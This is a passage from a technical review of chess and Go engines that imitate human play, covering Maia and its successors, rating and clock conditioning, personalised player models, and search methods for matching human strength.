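| 200 points | 77–79% |
| 400 points | 74% |
| 600 points (Maia 1100 and 1700) | 69% |
| 800 points (Maia 1100 and 1900) | 65% |

Even Maia 1100 and Maia 1900, the two networks furthest apart, choose the same move in about two thirds of positions. The simple theory is therefore partly right: players at all these levels share many likely moves. If the two networks also agree in about 65% of the positions faced by players rated 1100, then the gap of 4 to 5 points in their accuracy comes entirely from the other 35%, where Maia 1100 predicts the human move roughly 11 to 14 percentage points more often than Maia 1900.

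McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg emphasise that any two Maia networks agree more with each other than any of them does with Stockfish or Leela, and they suggest that Maia's moves form a distinct group. The margin is small for Maia 1900, which agrees with Maia 1100, a model of weak club players, in 65% of positions and with the strongest version of Leela, a superhuman engine, in 63%.

Some of the disagreement between the Maia networks may not reflect differences in human skill. Two networks trained on the same band from different random starting points would also disagree in some positions, especially where two moves are almost equally popular. Without a measurement of how often this happens, it is hard to tell how much of the 21% to 23% disagreement between nearby networks is due to the players.

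### The limits of nine separate networks

Because McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained each network independently, nothing links the predictions for neighbouring bands. Tang and colleagues call the result volatile, since Maia may predict the correct move at one level, a terrible mistake at the next and the correct move again at the one after that. They found that the probability of the correct move rose at every step from Maia 1100 to Maia 1900 in only about 1% of positions. This criterion is strict, because it requires eight increases in a row. If the steps were independent, a 1% success rate would mean that the probability rose at about 56% of them, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

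About 17% of positions met a less strict criterion, which allows the networks to choose a wrong move up to some rating but requires the best move above it. A tutor could use these positions to show a pupil what the next level of play requires, but for most positions the nine networks do not clearly show how play improves.

Separate networks also make poor use of the data, because each one learns only from its own band, although most of what it learns about chess applies to the others too. Together the nine networks have about 92 million parameters, according to Tang and colleagues. None of them takes the opponent's rating into account. The training games were all between players of similar rating, so they include no examples of how people play against someone much stronger or weaker.

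The rating range is also narrow, covering the middle of the Lichess population but excluding beginners below 1100 and players rated 2000 or above. Outside this range, a user can only choose the nearest network, which will be a poorer match. The games are fairly quick, typically with 3 to 10 minutes per player, so they are weak evidence of how the same people would play in a tournament game lasting several hours.

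A band of ratings mixes many personal styles, so a network for players rated 1500 predicts the moves most common among them, which may not be typical of any one player. In an experiment described by Microsoft Research, researchers continued training a Maia network on a single player's games. For people with at least 10,000 games, the personal models were over 4% more accurate on average than the ordinary ones, and some reached 65%. With fewer games, the ordinary network was often better. Given ten games by one of 400 players, the researchers could use the personal models to identify the player 86% of the time.

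Maia's play is less varied than that of the players it learned from, because it always plays the move its policy gives the highest probability. An opponent who finds a winning line can therefore repeat the same game indefinitely. According to the notes to *maia-chess*, CSSLab's public release of the networks, the Maia accounts on Lichess use libraries of opening moves for this reason. Choosing moves at random according to the policy's probabilities would also make Maia's play more varied.

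## One model for all levels of skill

Maia's successors take the desired rating as an input, so a single set of weights can play at every level. In this method, called skill conditioning, the network still learns to predict the move a person played, but it receives both players' ratings along with the position. After training, a user can change the rating for a fixed position and compare the predictions.

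A single network trained on games from all levels can learn what the levels have in common, such as which recaptures are automatic, and it needs the rating only for the differences. It can also learn from games between players of unequal strength. These games are rare, so Tang and colleagues, who introduced Maia-2 in 2024, gave them extra weight in training.

Maia-2's predictions also change more steadily as the rating rises. The probability of the correct move increases with every step up in rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. On the looser test, which allows the model's first choice to be wrong up to some rating, the share increases only from 17% to about 22%. Tang and colleagues chose not to force the probabilities to increase with rating, because doing so could hide real differences between levels.

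Sharing the weights may also remove some of the disagreement between models that came from separate training rather than skill. When Tang and colleagues varied the player's own rating in Maia-2, the chosen move changed in at most 22% of positions. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 disagreed in 35%, even though they cover a narrower range of ratings. However, the two figures come from different sets of positions, and a shared network could also understate real differences between skill levels. Varying the opponent's rating in Maia-2 changed the move in at most 6% of positions.

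### Rating bands and blended ratings

Maia-2 sorts players by rating into 11 bands: below 1100, nine bands of 100 points, and 2000 or more. For each band it learns a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts together with the rest of the network.

A convolutional network first turns the position into a set of maps of the board, each of which responds to some feature. The ratings play no part in this step. They enter in the attention layers, which combine the maps. In an attention layer, every map has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares one map's query with the keys of all the maps, converts the resulting scores into percentages, and uses these to take a weighted average of the values. Maia-2 adds a term for the ratings to each query:

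new query = query + (e_own, e_opponent) × W

Here e_own and e_opponent are the vectors for the two players' bands, and W is a learned table that converts them to the length of a query. Suppose one map responds to the player's own attacking chances and another to the opponent's threats. With a low rating, their scores might be 2 and 1, which convert to weights of 73% and 27%. With a high rating, the scores might be 1 and 2, so the map for the opponent's threats would get the 73% weight. Real maps seldom have such clear meanings, but the rating still affects which features of the position count most. *Playing Dumb* finds that a low rating mainly changes how Maia-2 uses its representation of a position, and hardly changes the representation itself.

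Bands are a coarse input. Players rated 1501 and 1599 get the same vector, a player rated 1601 gets another, and everyone from 2000 up to the world's best shares the last one. Zhang and colleagues wanted a finer scale for Allie. A vector for every single rating would leave few games to learn each one from, and would ignore the fact that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. Allie therefore learns just two vectors, one for a weak player rated 500 and one for a strong player rated 3000, and blends them for a player rated k:

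e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

For k = 1500, γ is 1500/2500, or 0.6, so the input is 60% weak vector and 40% strong vector. If one entry is 1.0 in the weak vector and −0.5 in the strong one, the blended entry is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4. For a player rated 1600, γ is 0.56 and the entry is 0.34. Each rating therefore has its own input, which differs only slightly from those of neighbouring ratings.

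Tang and colleagues preferred bands because play does not change in proportion to the rating. Blending does not require proportional change, because the blended vector passes through many layers that can respond to it in complicated ways before it affects the choice of move. Monroe and colleagues note that even a plain number would give the network the same capacity to represent differences in skill.

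### Reading the game as moves or as a board

Allie's design comes from language models. Its input is a sequence that starts with the time control and the two blended vectors and continues with the moves of the game. Each move is one token from a vocabulary of 1,968. Allie never receives the board, so it has to infer the position from the moves. It evidently learns to do this, because its first choice is almost always legal in positions from human games. In games of random moves, which are very unlike its training data, its first choice is legal 99.9% of the time overall and 96.6% when the king is in check.

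The network has 355 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues started from the weights of GPT-2, a language model trained on ordinary text, and continued on 91 million blitz games played on Lichess in 2022. They drew about equal numbers from each band of 100 rating points, because otherwise weaker players would have dominated. For each move, training reduces the sum of three errors:

loss = −ln p(m) + (t̂ − t)² + (v̂ − v)²

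The first and last terms, for the move played and the result of the game, are the same as Maia's. The middle term, for thinking time, is new; t̂ is the predicted time and t the actual time.

Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues published in 2026, went back to using board positions as input. Like Allie, it represents a player's rating as a blend of two vectors, but its vectors stand for ratings of 0 and 5000, so a rating of 1500 is 70% of the first and 30% of the second. Each of the 64 squares is a token with 352 entries: 12 for the type of piece on the square, another 12 for each of the seven preceding positions, and 128 for each player's rating.

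Attention between squares needs some information about where they lie. Language models commonly use the distance between words, but distance is a poor guide in chess. The corners a1 and h8 are as far apart as two squares can be, yet a bishop can move from one to the other. Monroe and colleagues therefore developed geometric attention bias, which adds a term to the usual comparison of queries and keys:

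attention weights = softmax(query · key / √d + bias)

The softmax function converts the scores into percentages, and d is the length of the vectors. To compute the bias, the network compresses the whole board into a short vector and uses it to mix a set of learned templates, so the mixture can change with the position. Each template is a 64 × 64 table with one number for every pair of squares. In one example, White has a rook on c1. The ordinary scores highlight important pieces anywhere on the board, and the bias highlights squares a rook's move away from c1. Together they highlight a pinned black knight on c5.

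### Accuracy on the same positions

Zhang and colleagues' test set of blitz positions allows a direct comparison. The sampling error of each figure is about 0.1 percentage points.

| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Parameters | Lichess games used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, network nearest to the player's rating | 51.6% | 92 million in nine networks | mixed speeds, 2017–2019 |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million | rapid, 2013–2023 |
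| Allie | 55.7% | 355 million | blitz, 2022 |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million | blitz, 2022 |
| Maia-3, small | 55.4% | 5 million | blitz, 2023–2025 |
| Maia-3, medium | 56.6% | 23 million | blitz, 2023–2025 |
| Maia-3, large | 57.1% | 79 million | blitz, 2023–2025 |

GPT-3.5, a general language model not built for chess, reached 53.7% when Zhang and colleagues gave it the moves as text.

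The test favours the newer models. Maia-2 learned from rapid games, in which players have more time and different ratings. The test set also gives about equal weight to each band of ratings, so it includes many players above 2000, whom Maia-2 puts in a single band and Maia does not cover. Some of the jump from 52.0% to 55.7% probably reflects these mismatches.

Combining the nine networks into one did little for accuracy by itself. Maia-2 leads Maia by only 0.4 points in this test. In Tang and colleagues' own test, averaged over three groups of players, Maia-2 scores 53.3%, against 51.4% for Maia 1500 applied to everyone. Using the best of the three Maia networks tested for each group raises Maia's score to 52.4% and cuts the lead to 0.8 points.

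The choice of baseline also affects how much of the gain is attributed to the architecture. When they trained Maia-2 on the same data as Maia, it reached 52.7% accuracy, so they attribute 73% of the improvement to the architecture and 27% to additional data. Measured against the best Maia network for each group, the architecture accounts for only about 0.3 of the 0.8 points, or just under 40%. Removing the attention to ratings from Maia-2, however, lowered its accuracy by a full point.

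Earlier positions make a clearer difference. They made Monroe and colleagues' small network more accurate, mostly in its predictions for weaker players. The researchers suggest that recent moves reveal something about the player that makes the next move easier to predict. Maia-2 leaves out earlier positions because, under the rules of chess, the current position contains nearly everything that matters for the next move. Leaving them out also speeds up training and lets the model handle puzzles that have no preceding moves. Earlier positions cannot explain the whole difference between the models, since the small Maia-3 scored 54.0% without them, 2 percentage points more than Maia-2.

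Larger networks help up to a point. Zhang and colleagues found that a version of Allie with 124 million parameters was 1.2 points less accurate than the standard one, while a version with 774 million was only 0.3 points more accurate. Halving the training data lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. They concluded that the supply of human games was the main limit. Maia-3 was then more accurate than Allie with less than a quarter of the parameters, which shows that the design of the network had also limited accuracy. In the small Maia-3, replacing the geometric bias with simpler ways of encoding the squares lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 0.8 points. Monroe and colleagues did not train both designs on the same games, so part of Maia-3's lead over Allie may come from its data, which spans 31 months of games instead of 12.

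### Very strong players, and Go

A rating is a useful input only if the games at that rating come from people. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) examined the accounts behind highly rated Lichess games and found that declared bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied between 12% and 42% of the unfiltered data at 2800 to 2900, and between 76% and 98% above 3000. There were hardly any such accounts among club players. A network trained on unfiltered games may therefore learn to predict engine moves when its input rating is 3000, while its predictions at 1500 are unaffected.

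Even on games by verified human players, Maia-3 becomes less reliable at these ratings, and Carlson's program Matilda uses an engine to correct its predictions. Stockfish evaluates the 16 moves Maia-3 considers most likely, and a small network uses those evaluations to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In blitz games by people rated 3000 or more, this raised the accuracy of move prediction from 60.1% to 66.1%. The gain was small between 2500 and 2800. Below 2500, Matilda runs without the engine and predicts about as well as Maia-3. This fits the view that very strong players calculate things that a network without search misses.

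Carlson found a similar effect in Go, starting from a network from KataGo, a superhuman Go engine. This network predicts human moves from the position, a strength and an era, whereas KataGo's main network is used to win games. Setting the strength to 5 kyu is comparable to giving Maia-2 a rating band. The era matters because players of the same rank may play differently in different periods, particularly in the opening, where theory changes.

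The network's policy can supply the moves directly, as Maia's does. KataGo can also combine this policy with its own search, so that it plays in a human style but calculates more. As in chess, search shifts weight from natural-looking mistakes to better moves, so giving search more influence will probably make the program play further above the chosen rank.

### The clock as an input

A rating describes a player's usual strength, but the same person plays worse with five seconds left than with five minutes. Maia and Maia-3 were trained without moves made in time trouble. Allie was trained with them and is given the time control, but not the time remaining. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) kept Maia-3's architecture and added four tokens before those for the 64 squares. One gives the time control, two give the players' remaining times,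 and one summarises how long the last eight half-moves took. Like the ratings, each remaining time is represented by a blend of two learned vectors, but on a logarithmic scale.

To isolate the effect of the clock, Dziwniel and Lu trained two networks with about 23 million parameters on the same 1.8 billion positions, one of them with zeros in place of all the times. They tested both on 1.49 million positions from games played in May 2026:

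| Share of starting time left | With the clock | Without the clock | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 54.76% | 54.18% | 0.58 |
| 20–50% | 59.41% | 58.60% | 0.81 |
| 5–20% | 59.60% | 58.45% | 1.15 |
| Under 5% | 59.05% | 56.61% | 2.45 |
| All positions | 56.19% | 55.46% | 0.73 |

The effect on the quality of play is easier to see when the networks choose moves at random according to their policies. On average, people lost 60 centipawns per move when they had plenty of time and 136 when they had less than 5% of it left. When time was that short, the network with the clock as an input lost 1.4 centipawns more per move than people did, which is within the margin of error. The network without the clock lost 14.9 fewer than people, so it was too strong. It had learned an average of calm and hurried play, which also made it too weak when players had time.

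Positions in time trouble also differ from others on the board, so Dziwniel and Lu changed the clock while keeping the positions the same. In positions where players had less than 5% of their time left, the human blunder rate was 11.6%, and the network's was 11.4% when it received the true clock readings. When the same network received clock readings from an unhurried game, its rate fell to 9.0%, which shows that a model can learn human error under time pressure.

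Dziwniel and Lu also compared Maia-3 with a larger version of their model, about the same size as Maia-3. On blitz positions without time trouble, the kind Maia-3 was trained on, the new model led by 0.42 points. Its lead was 1.34 points over all speeds and clock situations, and 4.92 points with under 5% of the time left. The last figure overstates the value of the clock as an input, because Maia-3 had never trained on such positions. When Dziwniel and Lu gave their model clock readings from other positions chosen at random, it lost 4.3 of the 4.9 points, but wrong readings can do more harm than having no readings. The 2.45 points from the matched pair are a better estimate of the clock's value.

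### Thinking time and resignation

People differ from engines in more than their choice of moves, and Allie makes two predictions about these other differences. One is how long a person will think before moving. The predicted times have a correlation of 0.70 with the actual ones but tend to be too short, probably because most blitz moves take less than five seconds and a cautious prediction stays close to that. Allie uses the predicted times to set how long it searches.

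Allie predicts one thinking time per position, regardless of the move it then plays. Dziwniel and Lu's model predicts one for every legal move, so a program using it can recapture at once but take longer over a sacrifice in the same position. The model's average error was 2.33 seconds, which rose to 3.75 when they removed the part that depends on the move. When people had under 5% of their time left, they moved after 1.2 seconds on average. The version of the model that included the clock predicted 1.3 seconds and the version without it predicted 3.1, so a program that used the second version would move too slowly in a time scramble to pass as human.

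Allie treats resignation as one more possible move. It resigns if it gives resignation a higher probability than any legal move and its value estimate for its own side is below −0.9. With this rule, it resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the person did and in 0.1% of the others. Even that low error rate matters because resignations are rare. People resigned in 0.5% of positions in Dziwniel and Lu's test set, and at that frequency, nearly one in five of Allie's resignations would come where a person would have played on. Dziwniel and Lu's own model was far less accurate on this set. It recognised 45% of the resignations, and only 29% of the resignations it predicted were real.

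### From a rating to a particular player

Further training of a Maia network on one person's games, the earlier way to capture a personal style, takes about 5,000 games. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, estimate that this means around 1,000 hours of play, and fewer than 1% of Lichess users have played so many games. Their method, Maia4All, needs 20 games and has two stages:

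1. They choose a varied set of players with many games each, the prototypes, and replace Maia-2's 11 band vectors with one vector per prototype. Further training adjusts both the vectors and the rest of the network, which becomes more sensitive to differences between individuals.
2. For a new player, they keep the network fixed and adjust only that player's vector. It starts from the vector for the player's rating band or from that of the most similar prototype, which a second network identifies from the available games.

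With 20 games per player, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. Training Maia-2 further on the same 20 games in the ordinary way brought practically no improvement. The first stage is essential because a network trained on only 11 different vectors has not learned to respond to small changes in them.

Tang and colleagues built on Maia-2 partly because they doubted that Allie's blend could express style. All its ratings lie on a straight line between two vectors, and style varies in more than one direction. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) trained a network of Maia-3's type and modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. One method starts from the blended vector for a player's rating and adjusts all 128 entries to fit that player's games, so the vector can leave the line. Another keeps the rating and adds a personal bonus or penalty to each of the five most likely moves.

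Hanna withheld every game that the eight players had played against one another, had the models play the same pairings, and compared the results with 1,609 real games. The free vectors mainly brought the models' wins, draws and losses closer to the real ones, while the personal adjustments mainly did so for their openings. With the personal adjustments, the correct assignment of models to players fitted the real openings better than any of the other 40,319 possible assignments, so the models had evidently learned something specific to each player. But Hanna also used Stockfish in every version to make poor moves less likely, so the models' strength did not come from human games alone.

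In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) learned vectors for 16 twentieth-century champions while leaving the rest of Maia-2 unchanged. Average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. They argue that accuracy is the wrong measure of style because it penalises natural variation. Suppose a champion plays move A 55% of the time in some position and move B otherwise. A model that always plays A will match 55% of the champion's moves there, while a model that plays each move exactly as often as the champion does will match only 0.55² + 0.45², or about 50%.

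Tang and colleagues also report perplexity, which avoids this problem by using the probability that the model gave to the move played, whether or not that move was its first choice. Perplexity expresses the model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely moves. It averaged 4.1 for Maia-2 and 4.7 for the best single Maia network, a larger relative improvement than in accuracy.

Sogliuzzo and colleagues use a different measure, which compares whole distributions of moves. They represent each move by the board before and after it, compress this to a point on a plane, and divide the plane into 225 cells. If P and Q are the shares of the player's and the model's moves in each cell, and M is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

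JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The result is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. In the example with moves A and B, if each move falls in its own cell, the model that always plays A has a divergence of 0.27, and the faithful one has 0.

| Version | Average accuracy | Average divergence from the champion |
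|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 with a vector for each champion | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| The same with a short search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The champion's own games, held back from training | – | 0.046 |

The version with search is the least accurate and the closest to the champions by the new measure. Sogliuzzo and colleagues take this as further evidence against accuracy as a measure, but they caution that search and compression may simply spread the moves more evenly over the cells. The new measure also ignores which move belongs to which position within a cell, so a model could swap a champion's choices in two similar positions and still get a perfect score. The version with search has a divergence of 0.101, which is also the smallest they found between the games of two different champions. It is therefore no closer to the champion it imitates than the two most similar champions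 are to each other.

The 19-point drop in accuracy is suspicious, because when Jacob and colleagues added search to Maia 1900 with similar settings, accuracy rose by about a point. Natural variation in a champion's play cannot explain the difference, because it limits the accuracy of all three versions equally.

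## From predicting moves to playing at the right strength

A network that predicts human moves well can still play much better or much worse than the people it learned from. Suppose 100 players rated 1100 reach the same position. Forty find the only good move, 30 choose one blunder and 30 choose another. A perfectly trained network gives the three moves probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. A program that always plays the likeliest move, as Maia does, will always play the good move here, although most of the players blundered. If the program instead samples, meaning it picks a move at random according to these probabilities, it blunders 60% of the time, as the players did.

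Move-matching accuracy again gives the wrong program the higher score. The program that always plays the most likely move matches a randomly chosen player 40% of the time, while the one that samples its move matches only 34%.

Adjusting the temperature, T, gives the options between the two. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The visit-count rule for weakening a tree search has the same form, with z in place of 1/T.

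| Temperature | Good move | Each blunder | All blunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 38% | 31% | 62% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 26% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The most likely move can be a mistake. If 40 of 100 players fall into a trap and the other 60 split evenly between two sound moves, a program that always plays the most likely move falls into the trap every time, while a program that samples from the players' moves does so only 40% of the time. Whether a low temperature makes a program stronger than the players it imitates therefore depends on how often those players make the same mistake. Judging by the ratings of the Maia accounts on Lichess, the weakest Maia networks appear to outperform the players they imitate. Jacob and colleagues conclude from this that, at the lower levels, mistakes that vary from player to player outweigh shared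 ones.

### A vote among weak players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the builders of Allie, studied this effect in detail in *Transcendence*. They use the word "transcendence" for when a model trained only to imitate outperforms every player in its training data.

They first prove that sampling at temperature 1 cannot achieve this. A perfectly trained model plays each move as often as the players do on average, so its expected result is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best player's. The proof assumes that all players face the same positions and contribute equally to the data.

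A low temperature turns the average into a majority vote. Suppose three players each understand a different third of all positions. Each player always finds the best move in those positions and picks at random among 30 moves in the rest, so each finds the best move about 36% of the time. But one of the three knows the best move in every position, so that move gets about 36% of the combined probability and every other move gets about 2%. The most likely move is therefore always the best one. The same holds for a single player who knows the best move but sometimes plays a random one.

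Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained several transformers, called ChessFormer, each with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games from January to October 2023. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models read and write games as text, one character at a time, and are not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. A model that fails to write a legal move in five attempts loses the game.

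A model that writes moves one character at a time does not always choose the most popular move, even at very low temperature. If 40% of players would push a certain pawn, 35% would make one knight move and 25% would make another, the pawn push is the most popular move. But the model starts with N, for knight, because 60% of the moves start with that letter.

Each model played 100 games against each of three weakened versions of Stockfish. The researchers had rated these versions at 1552, 1842 and 2142 by playing them against the Maia accounts on Lichess. They call the versions levels 1, 3 and 5. These are probably Stockfish's own Skill Levels, since the engine's conversion formula puts those at similar ratings, about 1440, 1730 and 2200, while Lichess users rate the site's own level 1 far lower.

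At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. This put the model capped at 1000 nearly 500 points above the strongest players in its training data. Neither model exceeded its cap at high temperatures. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the weakest model had played at the lowest temperature. For each of its moves, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and evaluated them with Stockfish. The low temperature raised the model's average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, and the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's top-rated move from 22.6% to 29.6%. A gain of about two percentage points per move is small, but a game had 38 such moves. The gains were uneven, exceeding five points in some positions, as one would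 expect if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, moves varied most among players rated up to 1000, less among those rated up to 1300, and least among those rated up to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy version of one rated 2000. The measurement supports this only indirectly, because positions that common come mostly from the opening and the endgame, and because it counts disagreement between two good moves as much as disagreement between two blunders.

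However, the rating label on a model of weak players does not fully determine how strongly it plays. A network trained on players rated 1000 can play at 1000 or at nearly 1500 with the same weights, depending on how the program picks its moves. All the opponents in the tests were engines, so the gain against people could differ. The researchers also stress that the vote only removes errors. They found no sign that it produces ideas none of the players would have had.

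### Why the likeliest move is too weak against strong players

At higher ratings the problem is reversed, and Maia 1900 is hundreds of rating points weaker than the players in its band. Jacob and colleagues note that each Maia network is stronger than the one below it, but by much less than the difference between the players they imitate. Networks that imitate professional Go players are also weaker than those players, and have reached only the middle of the expert range on Go servers.

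A second example shows how this can happen. Suppose a certain type of position usually calls for a knight retreat, but in one case out of four a defender stands on a slightly different square and a sacrifice wins. Players rated 2500 calculate the sacrifice and always choose correctly. A network that evaluates the position without looking ahead may not distinguish these cases, so it gives the retreat 75% and the sacrifice 25% every time. These percentages are correct on average. If the program always plays the likeliest move, it is wrong in 25% of the positions. If it samples from these percentages, it is wrong in 37.5%, because it also sometimes sacrifices when it should retreat.

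The probabilities here describe the network's uncertainty about what the players have calculated, rather than disagreement between people as in the example with weak players. Adjusting the temperature cannot supply the missing calculation. Even if the resulting errors are rare, they add up over a game. A program that makes a decisive error on 2% of its moves will make at least one in 40 moves more than half the time.

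The effect of thinking time supports this explanation. Maia 1900 keeps up with its own band in bullet games, the fastest kind, in which people have little time to calculate. When Jacob and colleagues added a search to Maia 1900, its accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points for games with three minutes per player and by 2.2 points for games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. For players rated 1500, the gains were 0.2 and 0.7 points. The figures for the slower games are uncertain because the sample was small, but at both levels the gain was larger in the slower games.

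### Searching without leaving the human policy

An ordinary search would repair the tactical errors but would also replace human moves with engine moves. Jacob and colleagues therefore charge the search for departing from human play. The program looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ × KL(π, τ)

Here τ is the human policy, Q(a) is the value that the search finds for move a, and KL measures how far π departs from τ. The constant λ is the price of departing. The solution is

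π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 100%. Each move keeps its human probability as a starting point and gains or loses according to its value. If one move is worth λ more than another, its odds against that move rise by a factor of about 2.7.

Suppose people choose three moves 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the search values them at 0, 0.2 and 0.5.

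| Human policy τ | Value Q | τ × exp(Q/λ) at λ = 1 | Probability | τ × exp(Q/λ) at λ = 0.2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 53% | 0.600 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.366 | 32% | 0.815 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.165 | 15% | 1.218 | 46% |

At λ = 1, the program still plays much like the human players, and the expected value of its move rises only from 0.11 to 0.14. At λ = 0.2, the rarest move becomes the most likely, and the expected value rises to 0.29. A very large λ reproduces the human policy, and a λ close to zero always selects the move with the highest value. Unlike random handicaps, this method guards against moves that no human would play, because such moves have a τ near zero and need a very large advantage to be chosen.

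Jacob and colleagues used this exact formula for Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. For chess and Go they used ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, which approximately solves a similar problem with the two policies swapped in the KL term. In the example at λ = 0.2, that version gives 22%, 18% and 60%, so it favours the best move more strongly. They found that having some penalty of this kind mattered more than its exact form.

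The constant c controls how strongly the human policy guides the choice of lines in the tree search, and so determines λ, which is about c/7 with the 50 rollouts that Jacob and colleagues used. They had each searching program play 1,000 games against the same network without search, with both sides sampling moves at temperature 1. The chess network was Maia 1900. The Go network was trained on about 73,000 professional games played up to 2014, and they measured its accuracy on games from 2015 and 2016.

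| c | Approximate λ | Chess: score against no search | Go: score against no search | Go: move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | – | – | 57.8% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 72.2% | 73.2% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 79.5% | 80.5% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 88.0% | 87.6% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 92.2% | 94.6% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 94.4% | 96.4% | 57.1% |

Strength and likeness to human play improve together over most of this range. At c = 2, where Maia 1900 also predicts its own band best, a score of 88% corresponds to a lead of about 350 Elo points. The program gains strength by playing less like a human only at the lowest settings. For comparison, the networks that KataGo uses to win games matched only 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves.

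The search improved the probabilities the program assigned to human moves as well as the accuracy of its first choice. It helped each Maia network even more when the network predicted players rated above its own band. A little calculation apparently changes a network's choices in roughly the way people's choices change as they improve.

None of these programs played against people, so the experiments don't show which value of c would make Maia 1900 play at exactly 1900. A lead over the same network without search may also shrink against other opponents, who make different mistakes.

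### Allie searches longer where people think longer

Allie was the next step, and its developers did test it against people. The number of rollouts N in its search depends on t̂, the time the network expects a person to think in the position:

N = c × t̂, rounded down

Zhang and colleagues chose c so that Allie averages 50 rollouts per move. If the predicted human thinking time averaged four seconds, c would be 12.5. Allie would then use 12 rollouts for an obvious recapture predicted to take one second, and 125 for a move predicted to take ten. They limited the search by rollouts rather than real time so that a faster computer would not make Allie stronger.

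More rollouts would normally also move the program further from the human policy, because λ, the penalty for departing from that policy, is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Going from 12 to 125 rollouts would cut λ to less than a third of its value. Allie's search keeps λ constant, so the extra rollouts in difficult positions make the values more reliable without giving them more weight.

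The study took place on Lichess over several weeks and covered 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. Five programs took part:

- Maia, using whichever of its nine networks was nearest to the required rating
- Allie without search, sampling its moves at temperature 1 with its rating set to the opponent's
- Allie without search, always playing the likeliest move with its rating set to 2500
- Allie with 50 rollouts for every move
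- Allie with the adaptive search

Skill calibration error is the gap between a program's performance rating and its opponents' average rating. The table shows the mean and largest errors over 200-point bands, along with the performance ratings at the two ends of the range.

| Program | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against players rated 1100 | Performance against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
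| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, likeliest move at 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 rollouts | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

The first column of performance ratings is consistent with the effect of the majority vote. Against players rated 1100, Maia was about 150 points too strong, while Allie was 34 points too strong when it sampled. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the choice between sampling and playing the likeliest move may not explain the whole difference.

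Against players rated 2500, both programs were more than 350 points too weak. They scored 12.5% and 11.1% against everyone above 2400. Maia's weakness there is unsurprising because it has no network for players above 1999, but Allie had trained on such players and received the correct rating. A version that played the most likely move at a setting of 2500 was meant to show how strong the network could be without search, but it still lost 75% of its games against players above 2400.

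The adaptive search removed nearly all of this deficit. Its largest errors were at low ratings. For players rated 1100 it was 96 points too strong, compared with 34 for plain sampling. Search evidently helps most at the levels where players calculate more, and a program for beginners may work better without it.

The two search versions have the same average number of rollouts and the same move-matching accuracy of 55.9%, but they differ by 210 points against players rated 2500. Searching more in positions where people would think longer seems to matter more than the average amount of search. The size of this advantage is less certain. If the games were spread evenly over the five programs and eight rating bands, each program would have about 187 games per band. With that many games, chance alone would put a measured rating off by about 25 points, and even a perfectly calibrated program would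 show a mean error of about 20. The highest band probably had fewer games than average, since players rated 2500 are in the top 0.4% on Lichess.

After the games, players could fill in a survey. Of those who responded, 28.9% strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, compared with 24.8% for Maia, and 38.6% strongly agreed that Allie was enjoyable to play, compared with 27.5% for Maia. All of them knew they were playing a program, which may have influenced their answers. Zhang and colleagues say a proper test would hide this from players and match them with opponents of similar strength.

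Some of the comments point to specific weaknesses. A player rated 2038 wrote that the sampling version had given up a piece for no visible reason, and that it did not look like a missed tactic. Sampling makes such accidents likely. If a network gives absurd moves a 1% probability on each turn, it will play at least one such move in about a third of its 40-move games. Another player noticed that the adaptive version took several seconds to capture a rook, although a person would have planned the capture a move earlier. Allie predicts the thinking time for each position separately and keeps no record of what it has already calculated.

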